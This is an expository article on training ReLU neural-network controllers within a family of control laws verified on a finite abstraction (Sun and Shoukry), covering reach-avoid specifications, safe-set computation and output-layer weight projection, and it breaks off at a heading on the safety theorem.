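# Training Neural-Network Controllers Within a Family Verified on an Abstract Model

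## The problem: a trained controller that must meet a specification

A controller is a function that maps the measured state of a system to a control input. For a mobile robot, the state might be its position and heading, and the input a steering command. Engineers have long derived controllers from a mathematical model of the system. More recently, they have also trained neural networks as controllers, which is attractive when the desired behavior is hard to write as a formula but easy to demonstrate or reward. But a trained network does not come with a proof that it will keep the robot away from walls.

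Sun and Shoukry proposed one way to supply that proof in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021). Their method first verifies a set of control laws against a model of the system, then trains the network so that its final weights represent a law from that set. Explaining why this works requires some background on control systems, the functions that neural networks compute, and what training does and does not establish.

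### The closed loop

Time advances in discrete steps. At each step the system has a state x, a list of n numbers, and receives an input u, a list of m numbers. The next state is

x' = f(x, u),

where f is a known function and may be nonlinear. A state-feedback controller Ψ computes the input from the current state, u = Ψ(x). Substituting this into the model gives x' = f(x, Ψ(x)), which describes the closed loop: the system together with the controller that acts on it. If there are no disturbances, the starting state determines the whole trajectory.

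Sun and Shoukry's main simulated example is a wheeled robot. Its state consists of two coordinates p₁ and p₂ and a heading θ, and with a time step of 0.1 it moves according to

p₁' = p₁ + 0.1 v cos θ
p₂' = p₂ + 0.1 v sin θ
θ' = θ + 0.1 u.

Checking that the current state is clear of obstacles is not enough, because a collision may already be unavoidable. The speed v is constant, so the controller can steer but cannot brake. Steering also acts with a delay, because u changes the next heading, which affects the position only one step after that. Suppose v = 1 and the robot faces a thick wall 0.05 ahead. It has not collided yet, but its next position lies inside the wall whatever the controller does. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a car that is already going too fast for its brakes to prevent a crash.

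### The specification

A reach-avoid specification is the requirement to enter a goal region within a time limit and never enter an unsafe region. For Sun and Shoukry it has two parts:

- Safety: at every time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the state lies outside every obstacle.
- Liveness: at some time step between 1 and a limit T, the state lies in the goal region.

A controller satisfies the specification from a set of starting states if every trajectory that begins in the set satisfies both parts. This is demanding because the set normally contains infinitely many states. In some states, such as that of the robot just in front of the wall, it is already too late for any controller to satisfy the specification. Sun and Shoukry therefore pose the problem as finding both the network's weights and a set of starting states from which the network with those weights satisfies the specification, rather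 than fixing the set in advance.

The terms safety and liveness come from the theory of computer programs, where they have a slightly different meaning. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) recounts the standard definitions, due to Alpern and Schneider. A finite stretch of behavior can violate a safety property, whereas any finite stretch can be extended to satisfy a liveness property. By this definition, "reach the goal within T steps" is a safety property, because T steps without reaching the goal violate it. Sun and Shoukry call it liveness, but their split is useful because the two parts need different proofs. To prove that the system avoids obstacles, it is enough to find an obstacle-free set of states that the closed loop never leaves. Proving that it reaches the goal requires an argument that it makes progress.

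Definitions differ in detail. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) allows a bounded disturbance at each step, so a state can have many possible successors, and it requires the system to avoid the unsafe region only up to the time limit. Sun and Shoukry require avoidance for all time, but only at the sampling instants, so in principle a fast robot could satisfy their condition and still hit a thin obstacle between two samples. Kresse and colleagues, whose model runs in continuous time, cover this case by also bounding the states visited between controller updates.

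### What a ReLU network computes

The networks in question use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative number by zero and leaves other numbers unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The smallest interesting case has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, for example

u = 0.5 − 2 · max(0, x − 1).

The neuron is inactive for x ≤ 1, where u = 0.5, and active for x ≥ 1, where u = −2x + 2.5. Both formulas give 0.5 at x = 1, so the graph is two straight pieces that meet at a corner. Training changes the numbers, which moves the corner and tilts the pieces, but the graph keeps this form.

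Larger networks behave in the same way. For a fixed set of active neurons, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so the network is a chain of affine maps (each a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector). Such a chain is itself affine, so u = Kx + b for some matrix K and vector b. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) gives K as the product of the layers' weight matrices, with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero. The conditions for a given set of neurons to be active are linear inequalities in x, so they define a region with flat sides.

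Every ReLU network is therefore a continuous piecewise affine function. On a bounded state space, this means that it has the form Kx + b on each of finitely many polytopes (bounded regions with flat sides). *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proves the converse for functions with a single output, showing that a ReLU network can represent any such function that is continuous and piecewise affine. A polytope on which the network is a single affine function is called a linear region, although Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six non-equivalent definitions in common use.

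Within one linear region, the network is a linear feedback law with an offset. For the wheeled robot, which has three state variables and one input, the three gains in K and the single offset b describe this law completely. Questions about the network's thousands of weights can therefore be restated in terms of which pairs (K, b) occur and where.

The number of linear regions can be a problem, however. With one hidden layer of N neurons and a d-dimensional state, the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients "N choose i" for i from 0 to the smaller of N and d. Sun and Shoukry's simulations use many small networks, each covering one part of the state space with a single hidden layer of 4 neurons. For the robot's three-dimensional state, that allows at most 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 15 linear regions per network. Depth makes the count grow much faster. Huchette and colleagues describe a single-input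 network with 4 neurons per layer that has 4^L regions for L layers, which is more than a million at ten layers. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. These results are a strong reason to use small networks in any method that, like this one, has to list a trained network's linear regions.

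### What training establishes

Two kinds of training are common. In imitation learning, the network learns from examples of states paired with the inputs an expert applied in them. The expert may be a person or an existing controller that is too slow to run on the robot. The simplest version, behavior cloning, fits the network to these examples by supervised learning, typically by minimizing the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the expert's.

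Reinforcement learning trains a controller from rewards instead of expert examples. The controller acts and receives a numerical reward after each step, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) states the usual objective, which is to maximize the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁, R₂, … are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight.

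Both objectives are averages, while the specification is a statement about every starting state. The gap is easy to exhibit for imitation. Take a network with a one-dimensional state that fits its training data perfectly, choose an interval from a to a + 2δ that contains no data point, and add the term

c · [max(0, x − a) − 2 max(0, x − a − δ) + max(0, x − a − 2δ)].

Adding this term takes three extra neurons. The term is zero outside the interval and reaches cδ in the middle, so the training loss is still exactly zero, but a large enough c can make the controller's output inside the interval arbitrarily wrong. Training is unlikely to produce such a contrived spike, but a zero loss does not rule it out.

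Feedback adds a second difficulty. An error in the input changes the next state, so the controller may face a state unlike any the expert visited. If the closed loop multiplies deviations by 1.2 at each step, an initial deviation of 0.01 grows to about 0.38 after twenty steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can compound even in systems where the effects of disturbances die out exponentially quickly, both with and without the expert in control. In the systems they construct, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in operation than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

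This result assumes a learner that is given only demonstrations and does not know f, whereas Sun and Shoukry assume that f is known. It also concerns smooth imitators, and a ReLU network is not strictly smooth because it has corners, although in the paper's own simulation an ordinary network trained by behavior cloning did accumulate large errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that the exponential growth disappears, under suitable stability conditions, if the controller commits to short sequences of inputs or if the expert's demonstrations include added noise. Their bounds apply to the expected error over a distribution of starting states and do not limit the error from any particular one.

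Rewards have a similar weakness. Suppose the reward deducts 100 points for a collision and a controller collides from one starting state in 10,000. The expected loss is 0.01 points, which a slightly quicker route from other starting states can offset. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes expected return as an incomplete objective for real systems, where violations may be rare but catastrophic. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) survey methods that express safety through the reward. They conclude that these methods usually produce safer controllers, but without a formal guarantee, and that the controllers can behave unsafely while they are still learning.

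Sun and Shoukry trained three networks by standard imitation learning, the largest with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, until the loss was low. For each network, they still found starting states that led to a collision. Networks trained on the same data by their own method avoided the obstacles from those states. Because Sun and Shoukry searched for failures, the comparison shows that bad starting states exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

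Even a large number of test runs can miss rare failures. A controller that fails from 0.3% of starting states still has about a one in twenty chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen runs. Kresse and colleagues report that a simulated car's controller showed no unsafe behavior in 1,000 sampled runs, but their verifier could not certify the controller because it found a possible violation after three time steps. They note that the sampling may have missed a rare failure or the verifier's calculations may have been too cautious, and the sampled runs cannot show which explanation is correct.

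### Verifying a set of controllers before training

Designers can obtain a guarantee about a controller at several stages. During training, the procedure can produce the weights together with a proof about them. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) does this with a certificate that trajectories converge toward one another. After training, a verifier can compute every state that the closed loop might reach and check whether any is unsafe. At run time, a filter can check each input before the system executes it and substitute a safe one where necessary. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a verified certificate in this way.

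Sun and Shoukry's method belongs to the first group, but most of its verification takes place before any network exists. A ReLU network is described on each linear region by a pair (K, b), so the method can analyze these pairs without knowing which network will produce them. It considers a bounded set of pairs and divides both this set and the state space into finitely many pieces. For each combination of pieces, it computes where the system could go next, which yields a finite model of the closed loop under every admissible controller. It then discards the combinations that could lead to an obstacle at the next step, or to a state from which every choice might eventually lead to one. The remaining combinations define a family of control laws, specified separately for each part of the state space, that keeps the system safe for all time. Training can then use imitation or reinforcement learning,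 with an added step that changes the weights as little as possible to bring every relevant pair (K, b) into the family.

The resulting safety proof depends on f, but not on the quality of the data, the size of the loss or the choice of training algorithm. A badly trained network from the family may wander aimlessly, but it will not hit an obstacle in the model. The proof carries over to a physical robot only if the model, with some allowance for error, covers the robot's actual behavior. For this reason, Sun and Shoukry added a bounded disturbance to the model for tests on a small robotic car.

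Sun and Shoukry describe their framework as removing the need for formal verification after training, which seems right for safety but not for liveness. They state that changing the weights in this way cannot enforce arrival at the goal, which depends on the data and on how well training goes. The trained networks therefore still have to pass a separate check for liveness.

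## A finite model that covers every admissible controller

Verification comes before training and uses an abstraction, a finite model whose transitions include everything the real closed loop can do in one step. A computer can search this model exhaustively, and if no path through it reaches an obstacle, then no trajectory of the real system does.

Control theorists used abstractions long before neural-network controllers became common. Tabuada's book *Verification and Control of Hybrid Systems* (2009) sets out the theory. In *Temporal Logic Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (2012), Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues automated the procedure for systems that follow a different affine rule in each region of the state space. Their algorithm uses the abstraction to choose an input for each region. Sun and Shoukry build on this work, but their abstraction must cover every network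 that training might produce, so it ranges over control laws instead of inputs.

### Cells and controller boxes

Sun and Shoukry divide a bounded state space into finitely many cells. Each obstacle is one cell, and so is the goal. The other cells are cubes with one dimension per state variable. The cells cover the state space and overlap only along their boundaries. For the wheeled robot, one simulated workspace had a uniform grid of 552 cells and another had a non-uniform grid of 904. Both grids split the heading into eight equal intervals.

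The second division is of the pairs (K, b) that describe the controller on its linear regions. With n state variables and m inputs, each pair consists of m(n + 1) numbers, or four numbers for the robot. Sun and Shoukry restrict these numbers to a bounded set and divide the set into controller boxes, 160 of them in the basic robot experiments. A network is admissible if every pair (K, b) it uses lies in the bounded set. The abstraction does not cover other networks, so the designer must choose a set large enough to contain useful control laws.

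A small system shows how the pieces fit together. It has a single state variable x and a single input u:

x' = x + u, with u = kx + b, and therefore x' = (1 + k)x + b.

The interval [0, 1] is an obstacle, [1, 2] is cell A, [2, 3] is cell B and [3, 4] is the goal. Everything outside [0, 4] is unsafe. Where an unsafe cell touches a safe one, the shared point counts as unsafe, so x = 1 belongs to the obstacle. The admissible laws have k between −0.5 and 0 and b between 0.2 and 1.2. Cutting this set at b = 0.7 gives two controller boxes:

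- P1, with k in [−0.5, 0] and b in [0.7, 1.2]
- P2, with k in [−0.5, 0] and b in [0.2, 0.7]

For the same k, a law from P1 moves the state further to the right than a law from P2.

### Where one step can lead

For a cell q and a controller box P, the one-step successor set contains every state that the system can reach from q in one step under a law from P:

Post(q, P) = { f(x, Kx + b) : x in q, (K, b) in P }.

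This definition combines every state in the cell with every pair in the box. It therefore covers a network with any number of linear regions inside the cell, even if each region uses a different pair in P. It also covers a controller that switches between pairs from one step to the next.

In the example, x' increases with x, k and b, so the smallest successor comes from the smallest values of all three and the largest successor from the largest values. For cell A and box P1, the smallest is 0.5 · 1 + 0.7 = 1.2 and the largest is 1 · 2 + 1.2 = 3.2. The same calculation gives the other three rows.

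| Cell | Box | Post | Cells it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P1 | [1.2, 3.2] | A, B, goal |
| A | P2 | [0.7, 2.7] | obstacle, A, B |
| B | P1 | [1.7, 4.2] | A, B, goal, outside |
| B | P2 | [1.2, 3.7] | A, B, goal |

Computing Post exactly is usually too hard for a nonlinear system, but an over-approximation, a set that contains Post and possibly more, is enough. The extra states can only add transitions to the finite model, so they may make the method reject a good controller but never accept a bad one.

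Sun and Shoukry obtained their over-approximations with TIRA, a Matlab library that Meyer, Devonport and Arcak (2019) describe in *TIRA*. The library takes a box of states and a box of inputs and returns a box that contains all successors. Treating the entries of K and b as the inputs of the combined function f(x, Kx + b) lets it handle control laws.

For a discrete-time system, the library relies on bounds on the partial derivatives of this function. If a derivative keeps the same sign throughout the box, the extreme successors lie at known corners, as in the table above. Two evaluations per coordinate then give the smallest box that contains Post. The robot's position meets this condition. Its first coordinate, for example, changes with the heading at the rate −0.1 v sin θ, and sin θ keeps the same sign on each of the eight heading intervals. The condition can fail for the next heading,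 because its derivative with respect to position has the sign of the corresponding gain in K, and a controller box may include gains of both signs.

When a derivative can take both signs, TIRA widens the result. Suppose k could range over [−1.5, 0] in box P1. The derivative of x' with respect to x is 1 + k, which would then lie between −0.5 and 1, and the true successors of A would fill [−0.3, 3.2]. TIRA first evaluates the two corners that would be correct for a positive derivative, getting 0.2 and 3.2. It then moves both ends outward by 0.5, the size of the steepest negative slope, times 1, the width of the cell. The result is [−0.3, 3.7], which contains the true set but extends 0.5 too far on the right.

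Other tools describe successor sets with more complicated shapes and often obtain tighter results. But a box is completely specified by two vectors, and it is easy to check whether two boxes intersect. This matters here because 552 cells and 160 controller boxes require 88,320 successor sets, and the program compares each one with the cells. Boxes are also quick to compute. Meyer and colleagues report that their fastest method took 0.37 seconds to compute one successor set of a traffic model with 99 state variables.

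Some options in the library do not give a strict over-approximation. For continuous-time systems, TIRA integrates the equations numerically and neglects the integration error. It can also estimate the required bounds from samples, which Meyer and colleagues say provides no formal guarantee. The discrete-time method avoids both problems if the user supplies correct bounds on the derivatives.

All of this assumes that f is known. Much recent research tries to relax that assumption, and *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) surveys ways to build finite abstractions from measured data. This is difficult partly because, as the survey points out, the conditions that relate the abstraction to the system contain the unknown dynamics. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) treats both the model-based and the data-driven case for monotone systems, in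 which, roughly, larger states and inputs lead to larger successors. The two-cell example is monotone. Data-driven successor sets could in principle replace the ones that Sun and Shoukry compute from f, but the safety proof would then also depend on the assumptions that justify generalizing from the data.

### The transition graph and its labels

The successor sets determine a graph whose nodes are the cells. Next(q, P) denotes the set of cells that the over-approximation of Post(q, P) meets. The graph has an arrow from q to q' if q' belongs to Next(q, P) for at least one box P, and the arrow's label is the set of all such boxes. In the example, the arrow from A to the obstacle has the label {P2}, the arrow from A to the goal has {P1}, and the arrow from A to B has {P1, P2}. Several arrows whose labels contain the same box can leave one cell, since the graph includes every successor that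 may occur.

Most abstraction-based control methods label transitions with inputs. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, select finitely many inputs and hold each one constant for a sampling period. For each input, they draw an arrow from each cell to every cell the system might then reach. The resulting controller only needs to know which cell contains the state. Yordanov and colleagues instead group inputs that lead from a region to the same set of regions. They keep a group only if it contains a ball of a chosen radius, so that the controller tolerates small errors in the applied input.

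With either approach, the input does not depend on where in the cell the state lies. An affine law lets the input vary with the state, which can pull nearby states together and make the next state easier to predict. In the example, the constant input u = 0.5 takes cell A to [1.5, 2.5] and, like any constant input, keeps the cell's width at 1. The law u = −0.5x + 1.2, which belongs to P1, takes A to [1.7, 2.2], which is half as wide.

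A controller box loses much of that precision because its successor set has to include the results of every law in the box. For A and P1, the set is 2 units wide. The designer also has to divide more dimensions, since the robot's controller has four parameters, compared with a single input. The advantage is that training can choose among the infinitely many laws in a box according to an expert's examples or a reward, whereas a table of inputs is already a finished controller.

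The same successor sets are also used to analyze networks that are already trained. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) divide the state space into cells and use a verification tool to bound the network's output on each cell. They then compute, step by step from the starting cells, which cells the system can reach. Their grid had 341,523 cells for a benchmark in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The output bounds hold for only one network, so retraining it means computing them again. Sun and Shoukry instead use the range of Kx + b over a controller box, and the resulting graph remains valid however often the network changes.

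*Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) also extends the labels. Each one combines an input with a duration, so the controller can act at longer intervals in some cells than in others. The usual fixed time step is the special case with only one duration. The main obstacle is still that the number of cells grows rapidly with the number of state variables. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) is about how far any such method can scale.

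### Working backward from the obstacles

To find the unsafe cells, Sun and Shoukry start with the set of obstacle cells, to which the example adds the region outside [0, 4]:

U₀ = the cells that are unsafe from the outset.

Each pass then adds the cells that no controller box can keep away from the current set:

Uᵢ = Uᵢ₋₁ together with every cell q such that, for every box P, Next(q, P) contains a cell of Uᵢ₋₁.

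The computation stops at the first pass that adds no cells. Every earlier pass adds at least one, so there can be at most one more pass than there are cells. The cells outside the final set are the safe cells.

Each pass covers one more step ahead. For the robot, the first pass marks cells right in front of a wall, and the second marks cells from which every box might lead to one of those cells.

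The computation can also be read as a game in which the designer picks a controller box and an opponent picks any successor that the graph allows. The opponent represents uncertainty about where in the cell the state lies and which law from the box the network will use. The final set contains exactly the cells from which the designer cannot prevent a visit to an obstacle. Yordanov and colleagues call such a set the adversary's attractor and compute it by the same kind of iteration as part of their algorithm for more complicated tasks.

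In the two-cell example, the first pass adds nothing. Box P1 keeps A away from the obstacle and the outside region, and box P2 does the same for B, so both cells are safe.

Deleting P1 leaves cell A with only P2, whose successor set [0.7, 2.7] meets the obstacle, so the first pass marks A as unsafe. Cell B stays unmarked in this pass because P2 takes it to [1.2, 3.7], which meets neither the obstacle nor the outside region. But this interval does meet A, so the second pass marks B as well, and no starting cell remains.

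In this method, a cell is unsafe if no box works as a whole for it, even if some individual law would. In the second result, A and B are both marked unsafe even though box P2 contains the law with k = 0 and b = 0.5, which gives x' = x + 0.5. From any state in A or B outside the obstacle, this law moves the state steadily to the right until it enters the goal. The cells are still unsafe because other laws in P2 can drive the state into the obstacle. For instance, k = −0.5 and b = 0.2 takes x = 2 to 1.2 and then to 0.8.

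*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* distinguishes sound abstractions from complete ones. With a sound abstraction, a controller that works on the finite model also works on the real system. With a complete abstraction, the converse also holds, usually up to a chosen precision, so a failure to find a controller is informative too. Sun and Shoukry's abstraction is sound but not complete, so proving that no controller can succeed from a given state requires a bound in the other direction. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) provides one for systems with finitely many possible inputs. Its algorithm identifies states from which a controller can reach the goal safely and states from which no admissible controller can. With both sets, a designer would know whether refining the model around a rejected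 state is worthwhile.

### The safe family and why it is safe

For each safe cell q, the safe family contains the controller boxes that keep the next state inside safe cells:

P_safe(q) = { P : every cell in Next(q, P) is safe }.

In the example, P_safe(A) = {P1} and P_safe(B) = {P2}. A controller may use any law from P1 while the state is in A and any law from P2 while it is in B. This leaves considerable room for training, since at x = 1.5 the laws in P1 produce every input from −0.05 to 1.2.

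The safety proof has two steps. The first shows that every safe cell has at least one box in the family. Suppose a safe cell q had none. Then for every box P, the set Next(q, P) would contain an unsafe cell, so another pass would mark q as unsafe. But the computation stops only when another pass would mark no new cells, so no such q exists.

The second part of the argument follows the system for one time step. Let x be a state in a safe cell q, and let the controller apply a law (K, b) from a box P in P_safe(q). The next state x' = f(x, Kx + b) lies in Post(q, P) by definition, and therefore in its over-approximation. Any cell that contains x' meets the over-approximation and so belongs to Next(q, P). All cells in Next(q, P) are safe because P is in the family. So x' lies in a safe cell and in no unsafe one.

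The same argument applies to x' and to every later state, so a trajectory that starts in a safe cell stays in safe cells forever. Control theorists call a set with this property invariant. The controller can switch laws along the way, because each step of the proof depends only on the law used at that step. Two linear regions in the same cell could use pairs from two different boxes, as long as both boxes are in P_safe(q).

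The family is also as large as the chosen cells and boxes allow. If no cell in a collection W is unsafe from the outset, and each has a box that leads only to cells in W, then the first pass cannot mark any cell of W, because each has a box that avoids U₀. By the same reasoning, no later pass can mark one. Every cell in W is therefore safe, and those boxes all belong to the safe family. A better search of the same graph would find nothing new, so a designer who wants more freedom has to change the grid, the controller boxes or the over-approximation.

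### Conditions on the guarantee

The second step of the proof assumes that x' lies in some cell. Sun and Shoukry define their trajectories to stay within the state space X, and their proof assumes that the cells cover the whole successor set. In the example, the successor set for B and P1 is [1.7, 4.2], which meets A, B and the goal, all of which are safe. If the model had no cell for the region beyond 4, P1 would enter P_safe(B), even though x = 3 with k = 0 and b = 1.2 leads to 4.2.

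Counting everything outside the modeled area as unsafe closes this gap. Reissig and colleagues do something similar by adding unbounded "overflow" cells around the region of interest and allowing no transitions out of them. Yordanov and colleagues prevent the problem earlier by permitting only inputs that keep every state of a region inside the modeled area.

Building the model also requires deciding whether to treat the goal as an ordinary cell. Sun and Shoukry draw no arrows out of the goal cell, yet their safety requirement applies at all times, including after arrival. In the example, two cells are safe if the goal has no outgoing arrows, but none are safe if it is an ordinary cell. In that case, the first pass marks the goal as unsafe because both boxes can lead beyond 4: from the goal [3, 4], box P1 gives [2.2, 5.2] and box P2 gives [1.7, 4.7]. The second pass then marks A and B, because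 their only boxes that avoid the obstacle and the outside region can lead into the goal.

One solution is to end the task on arrival, as the two-cell example does, so that the guarantee covers the time up to and including the first visit to the goal. This is reasonable if the robot can switch off or hand over to another controller, but the simulated wheeled robot cannot stop. The alternative is to supply laws that are safe inside the goal. With k in [−0.5, 0] and b in [−0.4, −0.1], the successors of the goal fill [1.1, 3.9]. Adding this third parameter box, for use only in the goal, makes A, B and the goal safe for all time. The state may leave the goal again, which the reach-avoid specification allows.

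The successor sets must also allow for model error. Suppose the true next state in the example is x + u + w, where the error w is never larger than ε in size. Each successor set then grows by ε at both ends. The set for A and P1 becomes [1.2 − ε, 3.2 + ε], and the set for B and P2 becomes [1.2 − ε, 3.7 + ε]. Both avoid the obstacle as long as ε is less than 0.2, and neither passes 4 until ε exceeds 0.3. The existing safe family therefore remains safe for any error below 0.2. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) covers such margins for controllers derived from an abstraction.

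Reissig and colleagues give a general formula for systems in continuous time. Let r be the half-width of a cell, τ the sampling period, w a bound on the error in the system's rate of change, and L a bound on the derivatives of f. The successor set then fits into a box with half-width

r' = e^(Lτ) r + ∫₀^τ e^(Ls) w ds,

centered on the point to which the error-free model takes the middle of the cell. The first term describes how the dynamics stretch the cell, and the second adds up the error over the period. With one state variable and r = 0.05, L = 1, τ = 0.1 and w = 0.02, the stretched cell contributes about 0.055 and the error about 0.002. The formula holds for a constant input, so a designer who wanted to use it with affine laws would have to include the effect of the feedback in the bounds.

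The bounded disturbance that Sun and Shoukry added for their robotic car enlarges the successor sets in the same way. Julian and Kochenderfer also enlarge theirs and examine how much error a system can have before the safety proof fails. Both proofs assume the bound, which must be justified by measurement or engineering knowledge. Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, requires a probabilistic abstraction instead.

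Near a cell boundary, a small error in measuring the state can cause the controller to apply a law meant for the neighboring cell, which may not be in the safe family of the state's actual cell. Reissig and colleagues allow for this by letting a measured state correspond to more than one cell. Sun and Shoukry measured the car's state with a motion-capture system, which probably kept such errors small, but their theorem assumes that the controller receives the true state.

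Finally, the guarantee applies only at the sampling instants. In the two-cell example this is harmless if the state moves directly from x to x', because the safe cells and the goal form one unbroken interval. In two or more dimensions, a path between two safe points can cut the corner of an obstacle. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (2025) gives an example in which some states appear safe with a sampling time of 1.5 but not with a sampling time of 0.5. The slower controller seems better only because its model leaves out what happens between samples, and the same inputs violate the constraints when applied to the continuous-time system.

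A safety margin around the obstacles can solve this problem. A robot that travels at speed v is never further than vτ/2 from its position at the nearest sampling instant. For the wheeled robot with v = 1 and a time step of 0.1, enlarging every obstacle by 0.05 is enough to cover the motion between samples. Yu and Dimarogonas (2019), in *Approximately symbolic models for a class of continuous-time nonlinear systems*, avoid sampling by dividing only the state space and leaving time continuous, but their result requires the system to satisfy a stability condition. The margin is easier to combine with Sun and Shoukry's method because it changes only the obstacles.

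## Projecting the weights onto the safe family

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, but it does not ensure that the resulting pairs (K, b) stay inside the boxes of the safe family. Sun and Shoukry therefore follow it with a weight projection, which changes the trained weights as little as needed to bring the pairs into a given box.

### The training loop

Each safe cell q gets its own local network, a small network that controls the system only while the state is in that cell. Before training it, Sun and Shoukry choose one box P from P_safe(q), with a view to reaching the goal. They then repeat four steps:

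1. Train the local network by gradient descent, using any imitation or reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. List the linear regions of the trained network that meet the cell.
3. Compute new weights for the output layer that bring the pair (K, b) of every listed region into P.
4. Install the new output weights, then either return to step 1 or stop.

The designer fixes the number of rounds in advance, and the last operation is always a projection.

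The procedure resembles projected gradient descent, a standard method that alternates gradient steps with a move to the nearest point of an allowed set. That method has good convergence guarantees when the loss and the allowed set are both convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Training a neural network's weights does not meet these conditions, which is why the projection leaves most of the weights unchanged.

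### Why only the output layer changes

Let h(x) be the vector of outputs of the last hidden layer. The network computes

Ψ(x) = W h(x) + c,

where W and c are the weights and offsets of the output layer, which has no ReLU. The projection keeps the hidden layers and replaces W and c with new values Ŵ and ĉ.

This does not move the linear regions. Their boundaries lie where a hidden neuron switches between active and inactive, and the output layer does not affect where that happens. The list from step 2 therefore remains valid after step 3.

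Strictly speaking, this is true of activation regions, on which the set of active neurons is constant. Stargalla and colleagues distinguish these from regions defined by the network's function alone. Listing activation regions avoids a problem that arises when a neuron's output weight is zero. The function then has no corner where that neuron switches, so a list of the function's regions would miss the boundary, and a projection that made the weight nonzero would create a corner that the program had not checked.

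Fixing the hidden layers also makes the constraints linear. On a region R_ℓ, the hidden layers compute an affine map h(x) = H_ℓ x + g_ℓ, where H_ℓ and g_ℓ are known. Substituting this into the formula for the network gives

K_ℓ = Ŵ H_ℓ and b_ℓ = Ŵ g_ℓ + ĉ.

Every entry of K_ℓ and b_ℓ is therefore an affine function of the unknown weights. A controller box sets a lower and an upper bound on each entry, so each region contributes 2m(n + 1) linear inequalities. The wheeled robot has three state variables and one input, which gives eight inequalities per region.

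If the hidden weights could change too, the constraints would contain products of unknowns. Take a network with one hidden neuron,

u = w · max(x − p, 0) + c,

whose law to the right of the corner p has slope w and intercept c − pw. Suppose that c = 0.9 and that the intercept may not exceed 1.2. A corner at 1.2 with w = −0.25 is allowed, because the intercept is exactly 1.2. A corner at 1.8 with w = −0.16 is also allowed, with an intercept of 1.188. Halfway between these two settings, however, the corner is at 1.5 and w is −0.205, which gives an intercept of 1.2075. The allowed set is not convex, and finding its nearest point is a much harder problem than the one Sun and Shoukry solve.

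### The projection as a linear program

Ideally, the projection would solve the following problem:

minimize over Ŵ and ĉ: the maximum over x in q of ‖Ψ̂(x) − Ψ(x)‖₁
subject to: (K_ℓ, b_ℓ) in P for every region R_ℓ that meets q.

Here Ψ̂ is the network with the new output weights, and the 1-norm sums the absolute changes in the m control inputs. The objective is therefore the largest change the projection makes to the controller's output anywhere in the cell.

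Sun and Shoukry minimize an upper bound on this quantity. Write ΔW = Ŵ − W and Δc = ĉ − c. At a state x, input i changes by the sum over j of ΔW_ij h_j(x), plus Δc_i. The hidden outputs h_j(x) come from ReLUs and are never negative, so taking absolute values term by term gives

‖Ψ̂(x) − Ψ(x)‖₁ ≤ Σ_i Σ_j |ΔW_ij| h_j(x) + Σ_i |Δc_i|.

Within one linear region, each h_j is affine in x, and so is the whole right-hand side. An affine function on a polytope attains its maximum at a vertex. The linear regions cut the cell into pieces, so evaluating the right-hand side at the vertices of these pieces is enough to bound the change over the entire cell. At each vertex v, the values h_j(v) are known numbers.

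What remains is to remove the absolute values and the maximum, which a standard device achieves with extra variables. Let s_ij stand for an upper limit on |ΔW_ij|, r_i for an upper limit on |Δc_i|, and t for an upper limit on the bound as a whole. The problem becomes:

minimize t, subject to
- Σ_i Σ_j s_ij h_j(v) + Σ_i r_i ≤ t for every vertex v
- −s_ij ≤ Ŵ_ij − W_ij ≤ s_ij for all i and j
- −r_i ≤ ĉ_i − c_i ≤ r_i for all i
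- (K_ℓ, b_ℓ) in P for every region R_ℓ that meets q.

The objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The program is small for the networks in the 2021 experiments. A robot controller with 4 hidden neurons has 5 output parameters, which makes 11 unknowns with the extra variables. It has at most 15 regions, which contribute at most 120 inequalities for the box.

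Minimizing the exact change in output instead of the term-by-term bound is also a linear program. On each linear region, the exact change is a sum of absolute values of affine functions of x. This sum is convex, so it also attains its maximum over a polytope at a vertex. The program needs one extra variable for each combination of input and vertex. Using the bound requires fewer variables when there are many vertices, but it may change the controller more than necessary, because the bound does not account for changes in W and c that partly cancel.

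### The safety theorem

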